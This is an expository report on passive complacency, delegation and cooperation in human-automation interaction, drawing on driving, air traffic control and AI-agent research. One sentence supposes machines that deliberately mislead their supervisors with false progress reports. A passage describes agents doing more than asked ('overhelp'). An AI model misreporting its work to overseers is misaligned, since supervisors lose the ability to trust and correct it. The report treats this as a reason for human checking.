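# Passive complacency and the shift from cooperation to delegation in human-automation interaction

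## What cooperation, delegation and complacency mean

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with automation, meaning a machine or program that performs a function a person used to perform. The field's early cases came from aircraft cockpits, power stations and chemical plants, and it now also covers cars, medical decision aids and AI systems. One of its oldest concerns is complacency. People who work with a system that rarely fails tend to watch it less, and when it does fail, they notice late or not at all.

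In a familiar account of complacency, a person starts out working alongside a machine, then hands the task over and stops contributing as the machine proves reliable. The account treats this handover as a sign that supervision has already begun to lapse. That may be right, but handing work to a reliable system may also be sensible, because watching it succeed takes attention away from other things. Telling the two apart requires clear definitions of cooperation, delegation and complacency, which engineers, psychologists and designers have used rather loosely.

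### One driver, two arrangements

A driver is on a country road in a car that can sense the lane markings. In the first arrangement, she steers, and the steering wheel shakes or nudges her back if she drifts towards the edge of the lane. If it nudges her by mistake when she moves out to pass a cyclist, she overrides it. In the second arrangement, she presses a button and the car steers itself. She still works the pedals, but she doesn't steer unless she takes the wheel back.

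*Human-machine cooperation in car driving for lateral safety* describes how French researchers tested both arrangements on a track. In one experiment, a device steered the car along the centre of the lane while the driver controlled the speed. In a second, the driver steered, and the car responded only when it strayed more than 60 cm from the lane centre. It gave either a warning (a noise on the side of the drift and a shake of the wheel) or a wheel movement that prompted the driver to turn back. Drivers who had handed over the steering found it hard to resume control in situations the device could not handle. The researchers reported "a suspicion of complacency", although they also thought that the drivers had spent too little time with the device.

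In cooperation, a person and a machine both act on a shared task, and each detects and deals with the other's effects on its own work, as when a driver steers while the car corrects her. This definition draws on a framework by the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc. *Cooperation between drivers and automation* (Hoc, Young and Blosseville, 2009) applied the framework to cars, treating driver and automation as separate agents whose goals can interfere in helpful or harmful ways. The helpful kind of interference here is mutual control, in which each partner watches what the other does and can criticise or correct it.

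Delegation means that a person hands the execution of a task or function to a machine, with or without continuing to supervise it. The driver who lets the car steer uses function delegation, because she defined the task (the trip, the route, the speed) and explicitly handed over one function within it. Task allocation is broader, because the person, the machine or a fixed rule assigns a whole task or subtask to either the person or the machine, as when a car parks itself from start to finish.

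Recent writing on AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without a human directing each one, has not settled on a meaning for "delegation". *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it narrowly, much as above, as the transfer of authority to execute a task on the user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds the transfer of responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and some means of establishing trust. The narrow sense is more useful here because, if delegation moved responsibility to the machine by definition, it would be hard to say what a user who never looked at the result had failed to do. An agent also differs in practice from a car's lane-keeping device, which has a fixed repertoire. The agent has to interpret a vague instruction, so its user may not know in advance what she has handed over.

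A person who delegates a task may still follow the work closely or loosely. Monitoring means watching an automated process while it runs, as the driver does if she keeps her eyes on the road. Checking means examining a finished output for errors, as she does if she gets out after automatic parking to see whether the car is inside the bay. A check afterwards is useless for steering at speed, but it may be all the supervision a draft contract or a piece of code needs, provided that it happens before somebody uses the result.

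Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is the user's belief that the system will do the task properly. In *Automation*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan ties it to the system's reliability, robustness, familiarity and understandability, among other things. Reliance is the act of using the system's output or leaving the system in control. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) reproduces in full a pilot's letter from July 1976 which shows that a user's trust in a system may not predict whether he acts on its output. The pilot thought the ground proximity warning system a great benefit to aviation, yet when it signalled him to pull up on an approach to San Francisco, he carried on and landed safely. He was descending fast on purpose, and he complained that the alarm gave the same warning for half a dozen different reasons.

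Over-reliance means relying on a system when it is wrong, or when its error rate and the stakes do not justify relying on it. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could hand a simple categorisation task to an automated aid. A third of the pilots kept using the aid throughout a period when it was failing. The students, if anything, used it too little, with only 35% using it under normal conditions and 50% under high workload. Judging over-reliance therefore requires looking at the particular user, system and moment, not just at how often people use a machine.

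### What automation leaves for the person to do

Once the car steers, the driver's job becomes what is usually called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it by who closes the control loop, meaning who measures the state of the process, compares it with the target, acts, and measures again. The computer does all of this, while the person sets the initial conditions, monitors, receives information and makes occasional adjustments. Sheridan and Hennessy compare the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff. Elsewhere, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

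In 1997, the engineers David Kaber and Mica Endsley drew up a scale of ten levels of automation that divides each task into four functions. Gawron reproduces the scale. Four of its levels are enough to place the two drivers on it.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting one | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
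| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In steering, the cooperating driver is close to shared control, while the delegating driver is at supervisory control, where the person takes part only in monitoring. If the delegating driver stops watching the road, steering becomes fully automated in practice, though nobody designed or approved it to work that way. A cooperating driver whose mind wanders still has her hands on the wheel and will have to help steer at the next bend.

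In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this remaining job is a bad one, concluding that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Designers who automate because they think the human operator is unreliable still leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to check that the automatic controller is working well, even though they installed it because it does the job better than a person. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

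Bainbridge's argument concerns the operator's knowledge as well as boredom. An operator who controls a plant by hand knows its current state and what it is about to do. This knowledge takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who only watches lacks the knowledge needed to judge the machine's behaviour, so automation sets the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". If Bainbridge is right, a driver who delegates may supervise worse than one who cooperates, even if both try equally hard.

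Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer only added to their workload. She did not conclude that people should check everything.

### Complacency, from a state of mind to a measurable shortfall

The word "complacency" entered the research literature through aviation. In April 1976 NASA opened a confidential system where anyone in American aviation could report an event that seemed to threaten safety. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months, and Billings and colleagues already suspected that growing automation was causing human problems that nobody fully understood. One report concerned an air traffic control centre in Miami. The processing of radar data failed for five minutes, and the indicator that should have shown controllers that their display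 had frozen also failed, so the screens still looked normal. This is a silent failure, an error that produces no alarm, failed test or other visible sign. Silent failures make complacency dangerous because an inattentive supervisor gets no warning that would give them a second chance to notice the problem.

The reporting system's definition of complacency, which researchers usually date to the same year, describes a self-satisfaction that may lead to a loss of vigilance and that rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a behaviour. In 1981 Earl Wiener, who studied human factors in aviation, described complacency only as a psychological state, marked by "a low index of suspicion".

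Neither definition gives an investigator much to measure. After a crash it is easy to call the crew complacent, and the evidence is often just that they missed something. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference work, records the objection that the term is a "folk model", which replaces one broad term with another instead of breaking it down into smaller parts.

One response was to measure the attitude by questionnaire. In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a 20-item scale of "complacency potential", with items on topics such as whether cash machines save time. When Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 students in 2001, high scorers did worse at monitoring an automated system for failures, according to Gawron, but they also did worse at a manual tracking task. Scores on the scale also correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire on everyday lapses such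 as failing to notice road signs. These results cast doubt on whether the scale isolates an attitude to machines, since it may largely pick out people who are inattentive in general.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, took the other course and described complacency by what people do. In their review it has three features:

- a person has the job of monitoring an automated system;
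- the person monitors it less than some standard or optimal level requires;
- performance suffers as a result, typically because the person misses a malfunction or reacts late.

The second feature matters most because, without a standard for monitoring, missing a fault would be the same as being complacent. A driver who glances away from the road for a second and misses a fault has not been complacent if the standard allows a second. The third feature is more problematic because it brings in luck. An inattentive minute counts as complacency only if the device fails during it. Experimenters can address this by planting failures, but outside the laboratory much substandard monitoring will go undetected.

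Complacency means monitoring or checking less than a stated standard requires, so that failures go unnoticed or are noticed late. This definition adds checking to monitoring so that it also covers finished outputs.

Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, means following a machine's advice in place of seeking or weighing other information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress the case in which people favour a system's suggestion "even in the face of contradictory information". A driver who follows her navigation device past a "road closed" sign makes what researchers call an error of commission. If she misses a speed limit because the device did not announce it as it normally does, she makes an error of omission. Automation bias differs from complacency mainly in that it concerns a decision the person should be making rather than a process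 the person should be watching. But errors of omission look much like lapses of monitoring, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias and complacency overlap and that attention is central to both.

"Passive complacency" has no standard definition. UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an article for software designers, calls all complacency passive, because the user does not check, and calls automation bias active, because the user sees a discrepancy and defers to the machine anyway. That division does not fit errors of omission, where the user sees no discrepancy, and researchers dispute whether complacency is passive. This report uses "passive complacency" more narrowly, to mean complacency in which the user has stopped contributing to the task and lets the machine proceed.

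Passive complacency requires both passivity and complacency. A driver who lets a device steer and watches the road as closely as it requires is passive in a sense, but not complacent. A driver who steers for herself but no longer looks over her shoulder, because the blind-spot light has never been wrong, may be complacent without being passive. A driver who lets the device steer, reads her messages and doesn't notice when it loses track of the lane is both.

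### Three claims in one

The statement that delegation is a sign of over-reliance and reduced monitoring contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that delegation reduces monitoring. To test it, researchers have to compare similar people doing the same task with and without delegation, and measure where they look or which problems they catch. A correlation is not enough, because people who would monitor less anyway may be more likely to delegate.

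The second claim is that the reduction in monitoring is excessive. People often delegate so that they can monitor less, and a driver who watched the lane as closely as when she steered would gain little from the device. Whether she watches too little depends on how often the device fails, how much warning it gives, how much harm a missed failure does and what she does with the attention she frees. Even strong evidence for the first claim doesn't show that the reduction is excessive.

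The third is that employers or designers can therefore use delegation as a warning sign to find users who have stopped supervising, but a real link between delegation and over-reliance can still be of little use for identifying individuals. In an invented example, 80 of 100 users delegate and 20 of those over-rely, while 2 of the other 20 over-rely. Over-reliance is then two and a half times as common among the delegators (25% against 10%), and a study of these users could truthfully report a link. But someone who treated every handover as a warning would be wrong about 60 of the 80 people flagged. Identifying the individuals who over-rely would require a measure closer to supervision itself, such as whether they ever open the output before they use it.

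## When handing over a function is still cooperation

A driver who lets a car steer itself still affects how it steers. If she enters a bend too fast, the car may fail to hold the lane, and if it takes the bend more tightly than she likes, she may brake or grab the wheel. Hoc called such effects interference. In his theory, cooperation depends on how two agents deal with interference, whichever of them steers. So a person can hand over a function and still cooperate with the machine that performs it.

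### Managing interference

Cooperation takes more than detecting and dealing with a partner's effects. Millot and Lemoine (1998), in *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, also require each agent to handle interference between goals, resources or procedures with the aim of making the other's activities easier. Two drivers who want the same parking space interfere with each other but do not cooperate, because neither is trying to help.

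Navarro (2008), in *Coopération homme-machine en conduite automobile assistée*, a doctoral thesis that Hoc supervised, lists four kinds of interference from Hoc's work:

- precondition, where one agent must act before the other can, as when a driver sets a speed for the cruise control to hold;
- interaction, where the two activities may disturb each other, as speed and steering do in a bend;
- mutual control, where one agent performs a task while the other simulates the same task in the background to verify it;
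- redundancy, where either agent could do the task and events move too fast to assign it in advance, so whichever is better placed takes it.

Any of the four can help or hinder, depending on whether it improves the performance of either agent or of the team.

Mutual control in this sense is harder for the human than for the machine. A lane-keeping device can compare the driver's path with the lane markings all day. To check the device, the driver has to work out where she would steer, which is much of the effort she hoped to save.

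Machines can also do little to make a partner's work easier, so the relationship is lopsided, and Navarro concludes that the human is responsible for the cooperation. Millot and Lemoine compared vertical structures, with one agent in charge of the other, and horizontal ones, with the two side by side, and found that choosing a structure was not enough to produce real cooperation. Both agents also needed the means to manage interference and to help with each other's goals.

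### Three levels of cooperation

Hoc sorted cooperative activities into three levels. Each takes more time than the one before and draws on more abstract information.

Cooperation in action is the short-term level, at which agents deliberately create, detect and resolve interference, and infer each other's goals from their knowledge of the work. Drivers sometimes resolve interference by working around the machine. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a set gap to the car ahead, so it slows drivers down whenever they close in to overtake. Navarro cites two studies, one in a simulator and one on real roads, in which drivers using it avoided this by pulling out early, and so spent more time in the left-hand (overtaking) lane.

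Cooperation in planning means building and maintaining a common frame of reference, which includes a shared picture of the surroundings, a common goal and plan, and an understanding of who does what. The two agents can hold this frame in different formats. A stability device may need a figure for tyre grip, while the driver only needs to feel that the road is slippery. The driver can update the frame by signalling before crossing a lane marking, so that a well-designed warning device treats the move as intended and stays silent.

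Meta-cooperation is the most abstract level, where agents develop a common code for communicating and a model of themselves and their partner. This level includes trust, as well as mistaken ideas about what a machine can do. Navarro describes anti-lock brakes, which rapidly release and reapply the brakes to stop the wheels from locking. They reduced accidents among young drivers but not older ones. The suggested reason is that older drivers kept pumping the pedal themselves, as they had learned to do in cars without anti-lock brakes.

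A person who delegates a function at one level may still cooperate at others. A driver who hands over the steering no longer cooperates in the action itself, except when she overrides the device. She can still take part in the planning if she knows what the device is meant to do, where it will stop working and how her speed affects it. Drivers do not always know these things. In *Human-machine co-operation in car driving for safe lateral control in bends*, which tested automatic steering, drivers' spontaneous remarks suggested that they had trouble working out how the device behaved and which functions were theirs.

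### Role, task and function

In 2002 Hoc and Serge Debernard, a specialist in human-machine systems, applied the theory to air traffic control and asked what a person hands over. They distinguished between roles, tasks and functions, which engineers often confused. A role gives somebody authority and responsibility over an area of work, such as keeping the aircraft in one sector apart. A task is a goal to reach under particular conditions, such as resolving a conflict between aircraft whose paths would bring them too close. A function is a part of the work that recurs in many tasks, such as calculating a turn.

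A designer can give a machine authority, the power to act, by letting it send the turn instruction to the aircraft. Responsibility means answering for the outcome, even in circumstances nobody foresaw. A machine works within limits its designers set and cannot answer for what happens outside them, so the controller stays responsible for the whole sector, including conflicts the machine is handling.

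A conflict among three aircraft illustrates the trouble this causes. In a simplified version, A is flying east and will cross the path of B, which is flying north. C follows B along the same route, a few miles behind. Suppose the machine can solve only two-aircraft conflicts, and the controller or an allocation rule gives it the conflict between A and B. It turns A just far enough to pass behind B, which resolves that conflict but puts A in front of C.

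The machine made no error in the task as defined, but the definition was wrong because it split a three-aircraft problem into parts that could not be solved separately. The conflict between A and C becomes a new task, perhaps for the controller, who has to undo a turn she did not choose. She cannot easily prevent this by watching more closely, because she had no way to tell the machine that she saw the three aircraft as a single problem.

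With function delegation, the controller first defines the cluster, the set of aircraft she wants to treat together. She puts A, B and C in it and decides that A should pass behind both of the others. Then she delegates one manoeuvre, "turn A behind C", and the machine works out the heading and when to turn, and carries out the instruction. She gives up the calculation and execution but keeps the diagnosis and strategy. This saves her less work than handing over the whole conflict, but the machine's action fits a plan she already has.

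Hoc and Debernard therefore describe complacency as a split in supervision, in which people watch only their own part once they and the machine have divided up the tasks. Under task allocation, the split falls between conflicts, so a controller busy with her own has little reason to look at A and B. If she instead delegates a manoeuvre within a cluster, the turn affects what she does next with C, so she is likely to notice if it goes wrong.

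The split counts as complacency because the controller can give the machine authority over A and B but not responsibility for them. Dividing work normally means that nobody has to watch all of it, and she would be right to stop watching A and B if she had transferred responsibility for them to a colleague in the next sector. With the machine she remains responsible, so some standard of monitoring still applies to her, though the theory does not specify how high that standard should be. The claim that people delegating a function keep a wider view is a prediction about attention that only experiments can confirm.

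### Cooperation modes in a car

Hoc and colleagues used the theory to classify driving aids by how the machine's activity relates to the driver's. Older scales, such as the ten levels Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 for remote-controlled submarines, instead describe what the machine does. The four main modes, in order of increasing intervention by the device, are perception, mutual control, function delegation and full automation. Navarro sets out the sub-modes, whose names are translated here.

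| Mode | What the device does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Adds information | A speedometer, or a display that makes a bend easier to see in the dark |
| Mutual control: warning | Signals that the driver is close to a limit | A sound as the car drifts out of its lane |
| Mutual control: action suggestion | Signals through the control the driver should use | An accelerator pedal that vibrates above the speed limit |
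| Mutual control: limiting | Makes an action harder | A pedal that stiffens near the speed limit until the driver presses harder |
| Mutual control: correction | Briefly takes over to restore a safe path | A prototype that steers the car back into its lane |
| Function delegation: mediated | Converts the driver's command into a different physical action | Anti-lock brakes |
| Function delegation: regulated | Performs a function until the driver switches it off | Adaptive cruise control |
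| Full automation | Handles both steering and speed | Control of the car when the driver is incapable of driving it |

The perception, delegation and full automation modes can run continuously, while mutual control acts only for a moment at a time, so it gives the driver no rest from steering. Mutual control also overlaps somewhat with delegation, because a correcting device briefly takes over steering from the driver.

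Anti-lock brakes don't fit well under function delegation. The driver presses the pedal and the device controls how the brakes are applied, but she never decides to hand anything over and cannot decline the help during a stop. Navarro moved them into a separate category, automation of the vehicle, following a distinction by Young, Stanton and Harris between automating the vehicle and automating the driving. This seems right, because if delegation included every function a machine performs beyond the driver's control, nearly everyone in a modern car would be delegating all the time, and we could learn nothing from the term about how well they supervise.

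When the device steers and the driver controls the speed, they still cooperate because each one's work affects the other's. Full automation removes this link. The device handles both functions, so the driver has no driving activity for it to interfere with. Hoc and colleagues foresaw uses for this mode when the driver is incapable or the risk is very high, for instance when steering in tunnels. The main danger they saw was that the driver would find it hard to take control again.

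The scheme does not settle which mode a designer should prefer. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) treat the choice between sharing a task and trading it back and forth as an open debate, which they had held in their classrooms for ten years.

### Delegation as a part of somebody's plan

Hoc studied people at work, while around the same time the Italian cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone studied software agents that act for a user. They treated delegation as the foundation of cooperation rather than a special case of it. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) argues that delegation must be defined before anyone can say what it means for an agent to act "on behalf of" someone.

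In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi say that an agent A delegates when it includes another agent B's action in its own plan because it needs or would prefer B to act. A delegates the action together with its result, although A may not know which action will bring the result about.

Delegation does not require an agreement. In weak delegation, A wants a result, believes that B is able to achieve it and will do so in time, and prefers to get it that way. A then adopts the goals of having B do it and of not doing it itself. A driver who follows a lorry's tail lights in fog relies on the lorry driver's steering in this way, though the lorry driver does not know it. In strict delegation, B also agrees to do the task, and both know that B has agreed.

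Even a careful person who delegates a task intends not to do it herself. This matters for the question of over-reliance, because a person who delegates steering will stop steering, and her inactivity alone is not evidence that she has also stopped supervising.

The theory also separates how much the delegator specifies from who checks the result. In closed delegation, A fully specifies the task and B merely executes it. In open delegation, A specifies only a result or an abstract action, and B works out how to achieve it. Falcone and Castelfranchi think that some openness is unavoidable and often useful, because A may lack the local and current knowledge to specify everything. A can check the result itself, leave the check to B, give it to a third agent, or drop it.

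Dropping the check seems to contradict the paper's statement elsewhere that control cannot be completely lost. The two are compatible if the dropped check concerns one action within a larger plan. A person who orders paper for the office may never count the sheets, but will still find out if the printer runs empty. This works only if the failure shows up later, while it is still easy to fix, and in air traffic control it might show up as a near miss.

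More capable agents create a further difficulty. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe an agent that gives "critical help", achieving the result A wanted by changing the plan, and one that gives "overhelp", doing more than A asked. Both may serve A better than literal obedience, but they may also wreck the larger plan if the agent changes its part without considering the rest, much as a competent turn behind B caused a problem with C. When A hands over part of a plan and leaves the method open, the two can end up carrying out a plan that neither fully knows. To supervise, A then needs to know what the machine's part has to deliver, even if A does not know how the machine will do it.

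Falcone and Castelfranchi also suggest that a client who delegates a task but takes back the planning or the checking does so because she trusts some of the agent's abilities and not others. On that view, partial delegation can reflect careful judgement about the machine, which is nearly the opposite of over-reliance.

### Interfaces for giving instructions

Designers have tried to build this kind of delegation into the controls for drones and robots. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, contrast adaptive automation, in which the system changes how much it does, with adaptable automation, in which the user decides this. They favour the adaptable kind and model it on the way a supervisor instructs a human subordinate. Supervisor and subordinate need a shared model of the work that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, so the supervisor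 can hand over a whole mission or a single step. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a company that studied the control of unmanned vehicles, likewise describes the user of such an interface as in charge of the adaptation.

Their best-known system, Playbook, is modeled on play-calling in team sports. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, explains it with the "Hail Mary" of American football, in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The play's name conveys a goal and a rough method, and leaves many details to the players. The captain can call the play as it stands or tell four of the players exactly where to run. More detailed instructions take longer to give but leave less doubt about what will happen. Similarly, a drone operator can call a ready-made play or spend time adjusting it.

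In Miller's account, giving an instruction helps a supervisor monitor the work because she then has expectations about what should happen and knows what to look for. He cites research on a supervising anaesthetist who reviews the initial plans of several subordinates, then hears periodic updates, and may be interrupted at any time if something deviates significantly. The anaesthetist watches each subordinate less than if there were only one, but is not neglecting any of them. In *Delegation and transparency*, also from 2014, Miller adds that if automation is to save people any mental work, they usually cannot be aware of everything it does and why.

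This arrangement works well for failures that a person or machine reports. A subordinate anaesthetist can see that a patient's blood pressure is falling and say so. A machine that does not detect its own mistake will report normal progress, so a supervisor who waits for news of deviations has no protection against silent failures. Miller's argument also assumes that machines do not deliberately mislead their supervisors, which he qualified with the words "to date at least". If machines can do this, supervisors also need to check the updates.

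Miller acknowledged another weakness, which is that instructions depend on unstated background knowledge, such as the rule that footballers may not shoot their opponents. He called this the "backplane" and noted that machines have only fragments of it, such as a drone's built-in routine for returning to a set point when it loses contact. The supervisor may guess wrongly which fragments a machine has. Miller wanted the system to raise possible problems before acting, for example by warning the operator that a play would bring the aircraft down to its minimum fuel.

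Some of the evidence for delegation interfaces comes from a simulated game of capture the flag. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments in which people supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using automated plays, manual control of the robots' routes, or both. As the title indicates, the flexible interface improved performance. This supports the claim that delegation lets people manage more machines than they could direct by hand. It is weaker evidence that they would notice a play going wrong, because a team may win more games even if its supervisor misses some of the robots' errors.

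### Delegating within a plan and withdrawing from the task

Suppose two controllers both let the machine turn aircraft A behind C. Anna chose the turn because she wants A clear of both B and C before she lets C climb. She does not follow the turn minute by minute, but she looks at A before she gives C its next instruction. Ben accepted a turn that the machine proposed and moved on to other traffic. If asked a minute later, he could not name the aircraft that A is supposed to pass behind.

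Anna is delegating within her own plan. She knows what result she needs from the machine and when, and she would act if it failed to arrive. Ben has withdrawn from the task, although he remains responsible for it. Their command records may look identical, and their outcomes will too if the machine makes no mistake.

Anna and Ben differ in whether they decide what to check, not in how often they look. After long experience with the machine, Anna might decide to stop checking simple turns where plenty of space surrounds the aircraft. That would be a decision about a function she understands, and she could defend it or get it wrong. Passive complacency is more like Ben's case, where he is still responsible for the check and hasn't decided to drop it, but doesn't do it. A person can also drift from Anna's position to Ben's without changing any setting, by calling the same play every day until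 she forgets what it was for.

To tell Anna from Ben, researchers need signs they can observe. Navarro, drawing on Hoc and colleagues, lists three signs of complacency about a delegated function: neglecting the information needed to perform it, supervising it poorly, and failing to correct its results. Neglect of information is the easiest to record, because a camera can track a driver's eyes on any journey. But it is ambiguous, because a driver who no longer steers needs less detail about the lane edge than one who does. Failure to correct is much stronger evidence, but it can appear only after the machine has made a mistake.

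## Why users stop monitoring, and when that is a mistake

Ben, the controller who accepted the machine's turn and lost track of aircraft A, had other traffic to handle. His lapse seems to have been a decision, perhaps a poor one, about where his attention was most needed. If he had had no other traffic, the same lapse would need another explanation. Psychologists have proposed several, and their predictions differ most for a user who has nothing else to do.

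### When other work competes for attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency as an active reallocation of attention. A user with several tasks cannot attend fully to all of them, so she shifts some attention from the task the machine handles well to those she must do by hand. In the 1993 experiment that began laboratory work on the subject, people missed more automation failures only if they also had manual tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice did not cure it. One would expect this of a habit that usually helps, though it doesn't prove that the habit is sensible.

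*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) presents a similar idea from economics. It models people who plan for different contingencies but can process only a limited amount of information. They end up unprepared for an event if it is improbable, if the right response to it is unrelated to the right response in normal times, and if preparing is more worthwhile when others prepare too. Automation failures often meet the first two conditions, because they are rare and a user's ordinary work gives little practice at correcting them.

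Nosrati and Motaghi (2025), in *The AI Complacency Model*, apply the idea of limited attention to generative AI. They propose that users who perceive an AI system as reliable shift from reading systematically to relying on quick rules of thumb, which makes them less vigilant. The extent of this shift depends on their knowledge, mental capacity and available time. This proposal is theoretical, not an experimental finding.

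If competition for attention is the whole story, a user with no other task should go on monitoring well.

### When there is nothing else to do

Passive fatigue is the tiredness that comes from long, monotonous work with little to respond to. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) put 48 drivers in a simulator for an hour. Half drove manually, and half sat in a self-driving car. Everyone had to brake when a picture appeared at the side of the road, roughly once a minute. In the first ten minutes, the two groups reacted equally fast. Between minutes 30 and 40, drivers in the automated car took 1.77 seconds on average to react, compared with 1.41 seconds for those driving manually. They also responded within the two-second limit less often (81% compared with 93%).

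The decline was uneven: the difference was not significant between minutes 40 and 50, but it returned in the last ten minutes. All the drivers pulled over every ten minutes to fill in a questionnaire, which may have roused them, and those in the automated car did not report significantly more fatigue than the others. Still, the drivers in the automated car had no competing task, so a shift of attention to other work cannot easily explain why they slowed down.

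Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, offer a different reason why too little work might harm performance. In their theory, a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit a reduced workload. The user may then be giving the machine all the attention she has, but she has less of it when a failure demands more. Grier et al. (2003) reject the assumption that watching is undemanding. They argue that looking for a rare signal takes effort, and that monitoring declines because people cannot sustain it. In laboratory studies the signals are typically 2% to 5% of events, and at work they may be rarer still. If Young and Stanton are right, designers should be able to help a bored user by giving her more to do, but this could make things worse if she is already working hard to monitor.

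Mind wandering, or thinking about something unrelated to the task, may also explain why users stop monitoring. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports estimates that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time doing it. The paper describes a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, who interrupted pilots at set moments during an approach to ask what was on their minds. The pilots' minds wandered more when there was more automation and they didn't need to interact with it. They could have used the free time to plan the rest of the flight, but tended to think about unrelated matters.

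Users may stop monitoring because of what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. A person forms a view of something when she first meets it, then applies that view without re-examining it whenever she meets the thing again in the same form. A user who decides in her first week that an AI assistant is good at arithmetic may never reconsider that judgment. People may also make less effort when they share responsibility, because they expect a partner to catch what they miss. Researchers have tested this idea by having people inspect circuit boards with a robot.

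| Explanation | Prediction for a user with no other task |
|---|---|
| Reallocation to other tasks | Monitors well |
| Passive fatigue | Starts well, then slows down and misses more |
| Shrinking attentional capacity | Copes while little happens, then struggles when a failure adds work |
| Limits on sustained effort | Starts well, then declines, especially if the watching is demanding |
| Mind wandering | May look at the display and still miss what it shows |
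| Premature cognitive commitment | Monitors too little while the machine seems familiar, however much time is free |
| Shared responsibility | Makes less effort if she thinks someone or something else is checking |

Several of these could be true of the same person in one afternoon. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may free attention, which then drifts to unrelated thoughts, but they add that mind wandering may come first and that researchers have yet to establish the direction. If daydreams count as another "task" that draws attention away, the reallocation theory can explain every lapse and no longer makes the prediction in the first row.

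The dispute over whether complacency is active or passive is partly about words. Ben is active in that he is working hard on other traffic, but passive towards the turn because he contributes nothing to it. Calling his complacency passive doesn't identify its cause, and the cause affects what would help him. A lighter workload might help a controller who has moved his attention elsewhere to start monitoring again, but it could make a fatigued controller monitor less well.

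### Missing a failure without being complacent

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were inferring complacency from missed failures, when even the best possible monitor will miss some. If a warning light stays on for three seconds, and an operator's other duties make it best to look at it every 4.3 seconds, she will miss about 30% of the warnings even if she monitors perfectly. To show that she is complacent, an experimenter has to work out how often she should look and then show that she looks less often. Moray and Inagaki also thought that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design", in a passage quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

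In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard. In an earlier experiment, they had asked 24 people to do three equally important jobs in a simulated cockpit: keep an aircraft inside a rectangle with a joystick, manage the fuel in two tanks, and watch four engine gauges that an automated system normally corrected. Each ten-minute block had 16 gauge malfunctions. The automation left two uncorrected for one group, seven for another, and alternated between the two rates for the rest. The group whose automation missed only two per block caught the smallest share of its failures and, according to an eye-tracker, looked at the gauges least.

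Bagheri and Jamieson measured how performance on each job depended on how often a person looked at it, then calculated the division of attention that would minimise total losses across all three. This division required looking at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, regardless of how reliable the automation was. The group with reliable automation looked significantly less often than that, so they were arguably complacent by Moray and Inagaki's criterion.

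Bagheri and Jamieson nonetheless doubted that this group was complacent. Its monitoring worsened over the first three blocks and then improved, and by the eighth block it was comparable to that of the other groups. They reasoned that complacency should grow, not shrink, as people get used to a reliable machine. The number of failures the group caught did not reflect the improvement, so an experimenter without an eye-tracker would have missed it. However, their argument relies on an assumption about how complacency develops, and it does not show that the participants looked often enough in the early blocks.

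The standard is also open to question, because it seems odd that someone should look as often at a machine that fails twice in ten minutes as at one that fails seven times. This result arises because Bagheri and Jamieson measured losses by the percentage of failures missed, so missing both of two failures counted as much as missing all seven. That suits an experiment in which the three jobs must carry equal weight. But if each missed failure does a fixed amount of harm, a more reliable machine should be checked less often, and how often depends on how much time and attention each check takes from other work.

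### When a check pays for itself

For a finished output, the calculation is fairly simple. Let *p* be the probability that the output contains a failure, *d* the chance that a check will catch it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

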